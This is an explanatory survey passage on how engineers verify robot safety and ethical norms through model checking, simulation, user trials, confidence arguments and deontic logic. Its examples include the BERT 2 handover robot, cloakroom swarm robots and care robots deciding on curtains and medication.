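Simulation can test sequences of actions as well as single answers. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes IS-Bench, which has 161 simulated scenarios with 388 safety risks. In one, the robot has to clean a kitchen sink that has an electric blender in it. To do this safely, it must move the blender before wiping, and the benchmark checks conditions like this much as an assertion monitor would. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also argue that yes-or-no judgements are not enough, and their benchmark includes 540 tasks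 that test safety over longer sequences.

None of these scores measures how often a robot would misbehave in someone's home. A model that gets 12% of ASIMOV's questions wrong would not mishandle 12% of household requests, because most requests are harmless and the benchmark deliberately concentrates on dangerous ones. The model could also do worse than its score suggests. As the e-puck showed, a series of reasonable decisions can still leave everyone in the hole, and real people may interrupt, joke or change their minds in ways the questions don't cover.

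### What researchers now regard as feasible

According to Farrell and colleagues' June 2026 report, based on a workshop with 30 participants, researchers have made progress in analysing neural networks in isolation, but turning those results into guarantees about a whole robot remains an open problem. The clearest successes are in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can limit what the robot encounters. Farrell and colleagues suggest that learned components may sometimes belong only in parts of a system that are not safety-critical.

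A list of goals from a June 2024 workshop puts shared case studies and templates for evidence within ten years, tools that generate monitors from formal requirements in ten to twenty years, and certified systems that combine neural networks with explicit reasoning more than twenty years away. These timescales reflect one group's hopes, and they may be too long because AI has advanced a great deal since the workshop.

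Machine learning was central to few of the workshop's 11 case studies. The most relevant one examined an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and uses neural networks to interpret sonar. Researchers verified those networks and parts of the control system, and used simulation as well. But people only supervise the vehicle, so the study provides little evidence about how a robot driven by learned models behaves around them.

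None of these studies applied formal checks, simulation and a user trial to the same learned controller. Researchers could start by replacing the route planner in Safe-ROS with a vision-language model and keeping the guard. In simulation, they could give each instruction in dozens of wordings and record how often the guard intervenes. A trial could then place volunteers in the robot's path, with a safety distance much larger than 5 cm. If the developers later updated the model, the proof about the interceptor would still hold, but the researchers would have to repeat the simulations and probably the trial.

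## How much confidence agreement between methods justifies

If three methods all show that a robot meets a requirement, engineers can reasonably be more confident than if only one did. How much more confident they can be depends largely on whether the same mistake could have produced all three results. In the BERT 2 study, the model and the simulator matched the user trial's success rate because the team had fitted them to it.

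### Writing down why the evidence is good enough

Engineers present their evidence to a regulator or customer as an assurance argument, a structured case that links evidence to a claim about a system. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines a type of diagram for such arguments. The main claim is at the top, smaller claims support it, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence. In text form, an argument about BERT 2 and unready people might look like this:

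```
CLAIM     BERT 2 never lets go before the person is ready
CONTEXT   practised, attentive adults in a laboratory
STRATEGY  argue from three methods
  CLAIM   the decision rule is safe   EVIDENCE  model check: 100%
  CLAIM   the control code is safe    EVIDENCE  simulation: 53 of 53
  CLAIM   the real robot is safe      EVIDENCE  trial: no violations
```

Every piece of evidence here is accurate, but the argument is almost worthless because all three methods barely tested what happens when the person is not ready.

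*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed writing a separate confidence argument to expose such weaknesses. The safety argument covers the hazards and the evidence about them, while the confidence argument gives reasons to trust each step. Engineers mark the links in the diagram that need justifying, and for each one they give grounds for believing it, list the remaining gaps in their knowledge and explain why those gaps are tolerable. The 2021 version of the notation includes these marks. Justifying the simulation evidence above would have required defending the monitor's definition of "ready", which would probably have exposed the problem.

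Confirmation bias is a known weakness of safety cases, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes a method that makes engineers look for ways the system may not be safe. Corroborative verification is open to the same bias, because teams search for errors when figures from different methods disagree but tend to stop searching when they agree.

### Thin evidence and false assumptions

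Nuclear engineers combined different lines of argument long before roboticists did, for example in the safety case for the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B power station. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, tried to calculate how much confidence a second line of argument adds.

They distinguish between thin evidence and false assumptions. More testing helps if there have been too few tests, but not if the tests don't resemble real use. In their example, a line of argument has a 10% chance of relying on a false assumption. Even if its assumptions are true, there is a 10% chance that the claim is false. They cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, so confidence is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The benefit of a second, similar line depends on how often both fail together:

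| Chance that both lines rest on false assumptions | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |

Confidence cannot exceed 90% here because Bloomfield and Littlewood give no extra credit when both lines of evidence are sound. Combining a test with a proof can raise confidence above that limit. The test alone gives 81% confidence and the proof alone gives 90%, but together they give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent. If the assumptions always fail together, the same formula gives 90%, so the test adds no confidence to the proof.

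Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are ever fully independent. Engineers who discover that their tests did not represent real use should also become less sure of their formal specification, because they have evidently misunderstood something about the system. Using separate teams does not guarantee independence either. Physicists around the world measured constants such as the speed of light for more than a century and were still overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements.

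### Three passes and one misreading

A simple calculation shows how a shared error limits confidence. Suppose engineers initially believe that a robot has a 70% chance of meeting a requirement. They then apply three imperfect methods, with these invented pass rates:

| Method | Compliant robot passes | Non-compliant robot passes |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 95% | 20% |
| Simulation | 95% | 30% |
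| User trial | 90% | 40% |

The robot passes all three. If the methods' errors are independent, the remaining doubt is the share of such results that come from non-compliant robots:

```
compliant, three passes:      0.7 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.5686
non-compliant, three passes:  0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4   = 0.0072

doubt = 0.0072 / (0.5686 + 0.0072) = 1.3%
```

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the engineers misread the requirement in a way that makes every method pass a non-compliant robot. For simplicity, the misreading does not affect compliant robots. A non-compliant robot's chance of three passes rises from 2.4% to about 12%, and the doubt rises to 6.0%:

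| Passes so far | Doubt if errors are independent | Doubt with a possible shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Model checking | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Model checking and simulation | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| All three | 1.3% | 6.0% |

The user trial halves the doubt in the middle column but barely changes it in the last one, where most of the remaining doubt comes from the misreading. As long as all the methods relied on that misreading, the engineers could not reduce this doubt below 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%, however many otherwise perfect methods they added.

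Adding a check based on a fresh reading of the requirement would reduce the doubt more than improving an existing method. If the new check were no better than the user trial but had no connection to the misreading, a pass would reduce the doubt from 6.0% to 2.8%. If model checking were improved instead, so that it passed only 2% of non-compliant robots rather than 20%, the doubt after three passes would still be 5.1%.

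The calculation changes when each method checks a different part of the robot, as in the study of the simulated Mars rover, because every part has to work. With five parts and 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole is 77% if the doubts are independent and could be as low as 75% if they are not. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, explain both calculations but no longer recommend them for general use, because both are very conservative and mostly ignore the argument's structure. Their new method distinguishes claims that cover different circumstances from claims that support the same conclusion in different ways. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) likewise found high confidence hard to reach when every claim in an argument had to hold, and suggested that several diverse arguments for the same claim might help.

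Some researchers object that such numbers give a false sense of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this danger, citing the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about the shuttle's seals. They would therefore calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is logically sound. The 6.0% above is no better than the guesses behind it, but the calculation is still useful for comparing possible improvements. For example, halving the chance of a misreading to 5% would reduce the doubt to 3.7%, a bigger improvement than making the model checking ten times stricter.

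### When a clean result is bad news

In the example above, additional passes can eventually increase the doubt. Suppose the engineers add checks with the same pass rates as the simulation and the same possible misreading. A fourth pass reduces the doubt to 5.6%, but each later pass increases it slightly, to 7.0% after ten passes. Even a compliant robot should fail each of these checks about one time in 20, so a long unbroken record of passes starts to suggest that the checks cannot detect the problem.

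Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an expert judging whether a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The expert can use a proof that the program matches its specification and a series of tests. The specification might be wrong, and so might the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether each test result is correct. In a robot simulation, the assertion monitor is the oracle.

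A second line of evidence often helped. With one set of beliefs, the proof or the tests alone left 12% doubt, and together they left 4.5%. With another set, adding the proof to the tests reduced the expert's confidence:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

This expert thinks that fewer than 1% of programs are perfect, so a program should rarely pass a strict proof against a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that any program would pass a proof against a wrong specification. A successful proof is therefore over 100 times more likely if the specification is wrong. When the expert adds the proof to the test evidence, the probability that the specification is wrong rises from 0.04% to 3.7%. The expert also believes that a wrong specification usually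 comes with a wrong oracle, so the 10,006 failure-free tests lose much of their value.

Littlewood and Wright do not claim that real experts hold such beliefs, and some of the numbers look implausible. They also looked for the reverse case, where adding clean tests to a successful proof reduces confidence, and did not find one. Still, the BERT 2 study contains a milder real example. The simulator's perfect score for handing the object to a ready person was a reason to examine the monitor's definition of "ready".

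### What the handover trial shows by itself

Most of the evidence about BERT 2's success rate came from the user trial, in which 88 of 100 handovers succeeded. If the robot's true success rate were 95%, the factory threshold, and every handover were independent, the chance of 12 or more failures would be only about 0.4%. The trial alone therefore nearly rules out that the robot meets the factory threshold. It also leaves no serious doubt that the robot exceeds the laboratory threshold of 60%, since a robot with that success rate would have less than one chance in 100 million of 88 or more successes.

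But the handovers were not fully independent, because ten volunteers did ten each. They had between zero and four failures each, and the variance between them was almost twice what chance would produce if they were all equally likely to fail. This could be chance, but it fits the observation that some people pull more gently than others. Allowing for this extra variance raises the 0.4% to roughly 3%, and a cruder test that treats each volunteer's total as a single result gives about 7%. BERT 2 probably does not meet the factory threshold, but the evidence is weaker than the simple calculation suggests.

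Treating the 100 handovers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 80% to 93%. Treating the ten volunteers as the sample widens it to about 78% to 98%. Both intervals are much wider than the ±0.1% that Webster and colleagues give for the average of their three figures.

Clean results on the other requirements also do not rule out rare failures. The real robot passed all 90 checks of its speed near a person, but if it broke the limit in 3% of handovers, it would still have about a 6% chance of passing them all. To claim with 99% confidence that a fault occurs less than once in 1,000 handovers, a team would need about 4,600 consecutive handovers without a failure, which would take 460 volunteers at ten handovers each. The simulator could complete that many runs in under four days, so most evidence about rare faults will come from models, which makes errors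 in those models especially important.

### The lowest of three estimates

The methods may not need to agree exactly. Webster and colleagues imagine three methods that estimate a system's reliability at 92%, 98% and 93%, and argue that all three agree on "92% or greater".

This wrongly treats each estimate as a minimum. If the 92% came from 100 trials, the true rate could easily be lower. A robot with a true success rate of 88% would have about a one-in-seven chance of succeeding in at least 92 of 100 trials.

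The lowest of three estimates is a fairly cautious choice if their errors are independent. If each is equally likely to be too high or too low, all three will be too high only one time in eight. If they share the same error, for example because none of the models includes distracted people, the chance is one in two. The three estimates must also measure the same thing. BERT 2's results for ready people did not meet this condition because the monitor and the human observers used different definitions.

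It would be better for the team to calculate a 95% lower confidence limit from each method and report the lowest one. If at least one method was valid, the reported limit would be too high at most 5% of the time, even if the methods' errors were related. It would probably be below 92%, but it would justify the words "or greater".

### Fitting, confirming and finding faults

A corroborative study can improve a model, confirm a result or find a fault, and these have different effects on confidence.

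Adjusting a model to match measurements is called calibration. It gave Webster and colleagues better models of BERT 2 but no new evidence about the robot's success rate. Calibration can still be worthwhile, because a team can use the improved model to study situations the trial did not include.

One method confirms another only if its result could have come out differently. In the BERT 2 study, the robot dropped the object in 3 of 100 hardware tests before the user trial, and then in 2 of 100 handovers with volunteers. Nobody had adjusted one count to match the other. Together they suggest a drop rate of around 2.5%, although anything from about 1% to 6% is plausible. The excessive starting speed is another example, occurring in 20% of real handovers and 13% of simulated ones. That gap is at the edge of what chance would produce, so the simulator may understate how often the fault occurs.

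One method can reveal a fault whether or not the others agree with it. The software crash in simulation should reduce confidence in the existing robot until engineers have repaired the code and tested the repair. The measured crash rate of 0.2% is also uncertain, because one crash in 500 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to slightly over 1%. The formal model's result of 88.0% does not reflect this uncertainty.

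### Robots in a cloakroom

The swarm study by Abeywickrama and colleagues provides a second test of the corroborative approach. Five cloakroom robots search a square arena, 3.7 metres wide, for three carriers holding people's belongings and bring the carriers to a deposit area. The robots may not enter a red zone beside the fire exit, and at most one may be in the amber zone around it. Fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the deposit area for more than ten seconds, so with five robots, a single stationary one breaks this rule.

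The team added a fourth level, a formal model in PRISM, to the two simulators and the physical trials. Cameras tracked the physical robots, so the results did not depend on the robots' own sensors. These are the average times in each 200-second run:

| Situation | Detailed simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
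| One robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The results from the formal model agreed with those from the other three levels that the robots break the fire-exit rule. This conclusion is secure mainly because the rule bars every robot from the red zone at all times, so one physical robot in the zone is enough to disprove compliance. The five physical trials alone would have been enough to establish it.

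The formal model added little independent evidence because Abeywickrama and colleagues built it from simulation data. They see this as a strength, since it keeps the levels consistent and makes each value traceable. They averaged the runs and gave the model 200 time points. In the version based on the detailed simulator, PRISM found a robot in the red zone at 46 of them, which matches the simulator's average of 46 seconds and is presumably the same figure.

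If the simulated robots had stayed out of the red zone, the formal model would also have shown them staying out, and two of the levels would have agreed on a pass, but the physical robots might still have entered it. The detailed simulator underestimated all three times in the table, and for the amber zone with more than one robot, the physical result was four times as high as the simulated one. The physical tests provided no evidence about the rule for stationary robots, so the violations found in the formal model are supported only by simulation.

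The modelling was more useful for finding problems in the design. The verification engineers noticed that the simulated robots went straight from picking up a carrier to searching for the next one, so the designers added a separate step for dropping it off. The model also showed that robots in the simple simulator spent more time avoiding obstacles than doing their task, and might keep moving out of each other's way indefinitely.

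### A test the models could fail

A held-out test would restore some of the independence that calibration removes. The team fits its models to one set of data, stops changing them, and writes down predictions for an experiment it has not yet run. If the results fall outside the predicted range, the models have failed the test, and the team reports the failure before revising them.

Repeating the BERT 2 trial with new volunteers would be a rather weak test, because the first trial measured the success rate so imprecisely that almost any result from the high seventies to the high nineties would fit. A better test would use a situation in which plausible models disagree. For example, the researchers could ask volunteers to pull too gently at first and then harder a second later. In the original formal model, the robot keeps taking readings, so it should detect the stronger pull and let go. In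 the repaired version, each sensor takes only one reading, so the handover should fail. The result would show that at least one model is wrong, and would also help show how the robot might treat someone who is not ready.

More volunteers with fewer handovers each would make the result more reliable. If people vary as much as they seemed to in the first trial, its 100 handovers provided about as much information as 54 independent ones. Fifty people doing two handovers each would provide about as much as 91. This would require more practice runs, because the original volunteers needed an average of almost five each.

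For the swarm, Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest placing a Bluetooth beacon at the fire exit and programming the robots to avoid it. They could predict how long the robots will spend in the red zone with the beacon, then test the prediction with the physical robots. They could not use the existing formal model for this, because it contains averages from runs without a beacon. The model would need to represent how robots move between areas and how the beacon changes those movements.

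If a team misread a requirement, such as a speed limit or a social norm, new data would not correct the mistake, because the team would judge the new runs by the same wrong standard. A second group should write its own monitor from the plain-English requirement, without seeing the first group's code or formulas. Both groups could then apply their monitors to the same recordings and examine every run where the results differ. Webster and colleagues give a similar reason for keeping system models separate: if engineers run model checking and simulation on the same formal model, both methods inherit its mistakes.

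For BERT 2, the second group could start with the existing trial recordings. If the group defined "ready" by what the person was doing, its monitor would give a different result from the original monitor for every missed pull. Those differences would reveal the faulty definition without another handover.

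## What changes when the requirement is a norm

Engineers can write the curtain rule for care robots as a formula, and a model checker will handle it much as it handles BERT 2's speed limit near people. If engineers disagree about whether BERT 2 kept to that limit, they can measure its speed with an independent sensor, but they can't settle by measurement whether a care robot ought to have kept the curtains closed.

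The curtain rule has exceptions, and nobody can be sure the list of exceptions is complete. The reason for a robot's behaviour can also matter. A robot with a jammed motor keeps the curtains closed too, but it isn't following a rule about privacy. People may also disagree about the norm itself, such as whether a carer should keep pressing someone to take medicine.

Failure is also harder to define. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that intruding on someone's personal space may not matter much, while dropping an object a robot and a person are carrying together could have lasting effects. They want researchers to rank such failures so that robots can fail gracefully. They also note that people must perceive a robot as safe, which may require a much larger margin than physical safety does.

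### Why "ought" is not "always"

The aircraft researchers wrote the rules of the air with G, the operator for "always", just as they would have written a speed limit. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, explain what this leaves out. They compare four statements about a driverless car:

- It *will* change lanes, perhaps because it is about to skid.
- It *can* change lanes, though it may never do so.
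- It *sees to it that* it changes lanes, so the change is its own doing.
- It *ought to* change lanes, though it may fail to.

If "ought" meant "always", the statement that the robot ought to keep the curtains closed would imply that they are closed now. Once the robot opened them, the statement would contradict the facts. Anything follows from a contradiction, so nobody could use the statement to work out what the robot ought to do next, such as closing the curtains and apologising.

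Engineers can partly avoid this problem by checking the remedy separately, with a formula requiring that whenever the curtains are open and the user is undressed, the robot eventually closes them. But the duty and the remedy then look like equal requirements, because nothing in the formulas marks the remedy as second best.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, makes these distinctions explicit. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a version by the philosopher John Horty, in which every possible future has a value. Their model checker finds the best and worst values each action could lead to, and discards an action if its best value is lower than another action's worst. The robot ought to bring about whatever all the remaining actions guarantee. It is permitted to do anything it is not obliged to avoid.

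Suppose an undressed user asks for open curtains, and the designers have assigned these values (which are invented):

| Robot's action | Worst future | Best future |
|---|---|---|
| Open the curtains | 0 | 4 |
| Keep them closed and say nothing | 2 | 3 |
| Keep them closed and explain why | 5 | 8 |

Explaining is the only action left, so the robot ought to keep the curtains closed and explain. If the designers raise the value of the best future for opening them from 4 to 6, perhaps because the user enjoys the sun and nobody walks past, the checker no longer discards that action, since 6 is higher than 5. The remaining actions no longer guarantee closed curtains, so by changing one number the designers have made a moral decision to give the robot permission to open them.

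Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found the same sensitivity when they checked a model of a published controller for joining and leaving a motorway. With a heavy weight on yielding, the car had an obligation to avoid a collision in the next step. With other weights, the obligation disappeared and the car had permission to drive aggressively.

In an earlier version of the model, the car had an obligation to avoid collisions only if it had already given up trying to join the motorway. This was because another driver could hit it whatever it did, and in this logic an agent ought to ensure only what it can guarantee alone. This seems fair, but engineers then have to assign the duty to the drivers as a group, or the analysis will omit it.

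The checker determines which obligations a system has, but not whether the system meets them. Engineers would need a second check to confirm that the system always chooses one of the actions left after the comparison.

### Can engineers check norms like any other property?

Some researchers see no great obstacle. Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues (2018), in *Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions*, built a tool called RoVer for people who design a robot's conversations and other interactions. Designers put an interaction together on screen, and a model checker compares it with a set of social norms in temporal logic. A norm against interrupting could look like this:

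```
G ( person_speaking  =>  not robot_speaking )
```

University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Authoring and verification of human-robot interactions* reports that RoVer checks the design as it takes shape and describes any violation in plain English. In an evaluation with nine application developers, the checks helped them identify violations and put them in context. The group was small, but the result suggests that designers can use model checking without reading its raw output. It does not show whether the people who talk to the robot would endorse the norms.

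Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, likewise expect that engineers can potentially verify the high-level behaviour of a system that follows mathematically specified rules. But they warn that a general guideline has to be simplified before it can be programmed, preferably to one clear interpretation. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, separate abstract norms from what they mean in a particular setting so that different robots can use the same norms, though someone still has to choose the right meaning for each setting.

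*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) gives a good example for those who think the main risk lies in stating the norm. It describes a smart-home program that can turn on the lights and start an evacuation. The designers gave "people are safe" a value of 10 and "lights are on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The program followed the principle of double effect, which allows some bad side effects but forbids using something bad as the means to something good.

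When a fire broke out at night in the model, the home did not evacuate the people inside. They needed light to see their way out. The lights had a value of −1 and were a means to safety, so the principle ruled them out.

Each part of this description looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it. The developers had not foreseen the result and could not agree on how to fix it. The published example also breaks the principle in a second way, which the paper does not mention, because the home intends the lights to be on and the principle forbids intending anything with a negative value.

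Dennis and Fisher conclude that stakeholder approval can't replace verification, and they suggest checking two kinds of property. The first concerns the reasoning mechanism, for example that it always picks the least bad option under its theory. The proofs about Asimov's laws on the NAO robot were of this kind, and Dennis and Fisher stress that these proofs did not show whether the laws matched anyone's values. The second concerns particular scenarios, for example that the home evacuates in every fire, by day or night. *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of slides by Dennis, adds "sanity checks" for safety and legal limits that should override everything else.

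Scenario properties are especially useful because people can agree on them without sharing a moral theory. For example, people who disagree about double effect can still agree that a burning house should be evacuated. Dennis and Fisher also imagine a system that learns its user's values, checks itself against standard scenarios, and reports any preference that conflicts with them.

### What formalising a rule can reveal

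The usual reply to worries about misstated norms is that writing them formally exposes the mistakes. The care-robot tools revealed conflicts that experts had missed, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas had a similar experience with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division.

One of these rules is "Right-of-way is given, not taken." Their first formula in effect obliged a car either to stay put or to have everyone else's permission to proceed. A car sliding on a wet road cannot stay put, so it would be obliged to make everyone else give way. They rewrote the formula so that a car without right of way must not proceed. All the cars could still obey the rule by waiting forever, so they added a duty on the group to let somebody go.

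A more serious problem was that RSS makes a car responsible only for accidents between itself and another car. If the car brakes repeatedly, the car behind may have to brake too, and a third car may hit the second. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret RSS as allowing a car not to refrain from contributing to such an accident. In their logic, failing to refrain from an action when one could is the same as doing it, so RSS permits cars to facilitate accidents between other cars.

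Mobileye could object that leaving an accident out of a car's calculations is different from permitting the car to cause it. If so, the rule was translated wrongly, but only someone who knows the rule's purpose can decide whether the objection is right. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also left out two of the six rules as too vague to formalise. One of them was "Be careful of areas with limited visibility", which is an important part of good driving.

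Formalising rules therefore addresses part of the worry. It is good at exposing conflicts and unexpected permissions among written rules, but people still have to recognise a consequence as wrong. It is much weaker at revealing considerations that nobody wrote down.

### Learning the rule from ethicists

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) had a program derive a principle from cases that ethicists had already judged, instead of writing one and then looking for mistakes. In one set of cases, a car has to decide whether to take control from its driver. Each action gets a score for how well it satisfies each duty, such as staying in lane or respecting the driver's autonomy.

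Suppose a driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores −1 and 1. Taking control is therefore better by 2 on staying in lane and worse by 2 on autonomy. The ethicist judged that the car should take control. GenEth then looks for the most general principle that agrees with all the judgements so far.

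After six driving cases, the principle had five conditions, and an action was preferable if it met any one of them. Three were very simple: the action is better at staying in lane, better at preventing a collision, or better at preventing imminent harm to people.

This principle fits all six cases but can contradict itself in a seventh. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver swerves into an empty lane. If the car took control, it would stay in its lane and hit the child. Under the principle, taking control is preferable because it is better for staying in lane, but leaving the driver alone is also preferable because it is better for preventing harm. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle. A logical search for two actions that are each preferable to the other would find the contradiction without anyone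 having to imagine this case.

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth with what they call an ethical Turing test. An ethicist and the program answer the same questions, and the program passes if enough of its answers match. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. (The paper gives 28 questions for each area, but its total of 140 answers fits 28 altogether.)

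The five ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of their 140 answers (88%). A majority agreed with it on every question, and all five did on 17 questions. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without those answers, the rate is 95 of 112 (85%). About 60% of the questions were cases from which GenEth had learned its principles, and the paper gives no separate rate for the new ones.

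The test is good evidence that the program reproduces the judgements it learned from, and some evidence that other ethicists share them. It compares choices but not the reasons for them, and it can't reveal a contradiction in a case it doesn't include.

The most disputed questions were about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson argue that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. This is a sensible limit where a robot can hand the decision to a person. But if no one else is there, a care robot that leaves the patient alone is also making a decision.

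### A patient who refuses medicine

Dyoub and Lisi (2025) study a similar choice in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*. A care robot brings medicine to a competent adult, who refuses it. The robot uses the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition to estimate the risk of harm. It accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if the risk is medium and tries again immediately if the risk is high. The rules use fuzzy logic, so a patient's condition can be, for example, "bad" to degree 0.8.

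Dyoub and Lisi translated the rules into a Petri net, a network that shows how facts trigger rules and how rules produce new facts. They used it for three checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Structure of the rules | no gaps, loops or redundant rules |
| Comparison with the experts' reference model | one factor and one rule missing |
| Two reference results, after repair | one passed, one failed |

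The original rules left out the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. The structural check could not have found this omission, because the rules were complete for the factors they included.

For the last check, an expert supplied two situations and the minimum confidence required in the model's conclusion. In the first, the illness is "high" to degree 0.9 and the patient's mental condition is "bad" to degree 0.8. The model multiplies the lower degree by the rule's certainty of 0.9, which gives 0.72, above the required 0.70. In the second, the robot should try again later, but the model's confidence was only 0.64. That calculation leaves out the certainty of the second rule, and including it, as the paper's own formula requires, would lower the figure to 0.51.

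Dyoub and Lisi conclude that the model contains errors. But after the repair, the model has the same rules and certainties as the reference model, so the reference model would fail the same test. Because the experts' reference contradicts itself, the failure does not show whether the rules or the required confidence should change.

Both models also always rate the risk as medium or high if the illness is clearly severe, so the robot never accepts a refusal. A patient might notice this first, because the robot would keep coming back even to a competent adult who had made a considered decision. This may be an error, but the checks could not flag it because the rules and the reference agree. Dyoub and Lisi ran no trial with people, and they leave how to build better reference models to future work.

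### What people can and cannot settle

In the BERT 2 trial, researchers needed people mainly for their hands, gaze and timing. To verify a norm, they also need people's opinions. A trial can measure whether people comply with a robot, understand its behaviour, accept it or think it morally right.

People can comply with a robot, understand its reasons or accept its behaviour without approving of the norm it follows. Visitors to the Robot House complied with a robot they did not trust. A resident might understand why the robot won't open the curtains and still find the refusal insulting. Another might accept constant reminders because complaining is tiring, while thinking that the robot should not be giving them. A study that measures only compliance, understanding or acceptance should not report the result as approval of the norm.

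The answer also depends on who is asked. Charisi and colleagues distinguish the needs of designers, users and regulators, and cite a poll in which opinions on whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink depended on who owned the robot. They also stress that trust is not the same as ethics, since trust concerns how each person views a robot.

People may respond to how well someone explains a moral judgement as much as to the judgement itself. PsyPost's *AI generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers study finds* describes a survey in which 286 American adults compared ten pairs of answers to ethical questions. In each pair, a person had written one answer and GPT-4, an older language model, had written the other. Participants didn't know this and consistently rated the model's answers more favourably, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*.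 This shows that people liked the model's moral explanations, but not that a robot following its advice would act well.

Majority approval does not make conduct right either. If nine residents of a care home are happy for a robot to announce everyone's medicines in the lounge, the tenth still has a claim to privacy. A survey can reveal the tenth resident's objection, but counting votes is a poor way to decide whether it should prevail.

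Some norms are also hard to test because they matter most in situations that nobody should stage. Researchers can't expose a resident at a window, withhold needed medicine or leave someone frightened on the floor to see what the robot does. They can use actors, mannequins, written scenarios or a harmless rule with the same structure, such as a robot refusing to open a cupboard until a volunteer puts on a hat. This would show how people react to a conditional refusal, but the volunteer would have much less at stake than a resident who loses control of their own bedroom.

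### Four claims about the curtain rule

No single method covers all of this, so an assurance argument for the curtain rule needs several separate claims. It could rest on these four:

| Claim | Best method | Finding that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is rightly stated | Discussion of scenarios with residents, carers, lawyers and ethicists | A logical search finds permitted behaviour that they all reject |
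| The decision module follows the rule | Model checking | In simulation, the robot opens the curtains on someone who undressed after asking |
| The robot correctly perceives the facts the rule needs | Tests of the physical robot's perception | A probabilistic model shows that small errors build up over repeated readings |
| Those affected accept the result | A trial lasting several weeks, with interviews | The robot's logs show that it almost never refused a request |

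The people discussing the rule should look closely at its last exception, which makes the robot open the curtains for an undressed user who is highly distressed, whatever the cause. If a resident asked for open curtains and then panicked because a stranger was standing outside, the robot would open them. A search tool can find this case if someone lists it as unwanted, so the group should alternate between discussion and search.

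Model checking suits the second claim because the decision depends only on whether the user has asked, is undressed and is distressed, which gives just eight combinations. But the proof may assume that these facts stay the same while the robot drives to the window. A simulation would test that assumption by running the real code with a person who keeps moving and changing clothes.

Perception is probably the weakest part. Researchers could test the robot with mannequins and adult volunteers in swimwear, but they would also need dressing gowns, towels and blankets, in poor light. Suppose the robot wrongly classifies an undressed person as dressed in 1% of readings. As with BERT 2's repeated readings, small errors add up. If the robot checks once a second after refusing, opens the curtains as soon as a reading says "dressed", and makes independent errors, the chance of a wrongful opening within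 a minute is:

```
1 - 0.99^60 = 45%
```

Errors from one camera angle would probably repeat, which would lower the figure, but a test of single images could not show by how much. Recognising distress may be even harder, and Dennis lists how to get the information needed for ethical reasoning as one of the field's open questions.

For the fourth claim, suppose that residents are happy with the robot after six weeks, but the logs show only two refusals. The residents have then accepted a robot that opens curtains on request, but the trial has shown little about whether they accept refusals. The researchers would have to extend the trial or interview the two people whose requests were refused.

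All four claims have to hold, but the first and fourth can conflict. If residents reject a rule that the experts thought right, that is a reason to reopen the discussion, though it doesn't prove the rule wrong. The rule mainly protects the resident's own dignity, so a competent resident's objection should carry a lot of weight. It should carry less if the undressed person is a roommate.

### From one rule to the whole robot

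An argument about curtains doesn't show that a care home should have the robot at all. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, offer a template, called PRAISE, for that larger question. The main claim is that using the system in its intended setting is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. In outline, the argument looks like this:

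```
CLAIM    use of the system is ethically acceptable
  JUSTICE    benefits, risks and limits on autonomy are
             fairly distributed
    BENEFICENCE       people benefit from the system
    NON-MALEFICENCE   it does no unjustified harm
    AUTONOMY          it respects people's control of their lives
SUPPORT  transparency, at every level
```

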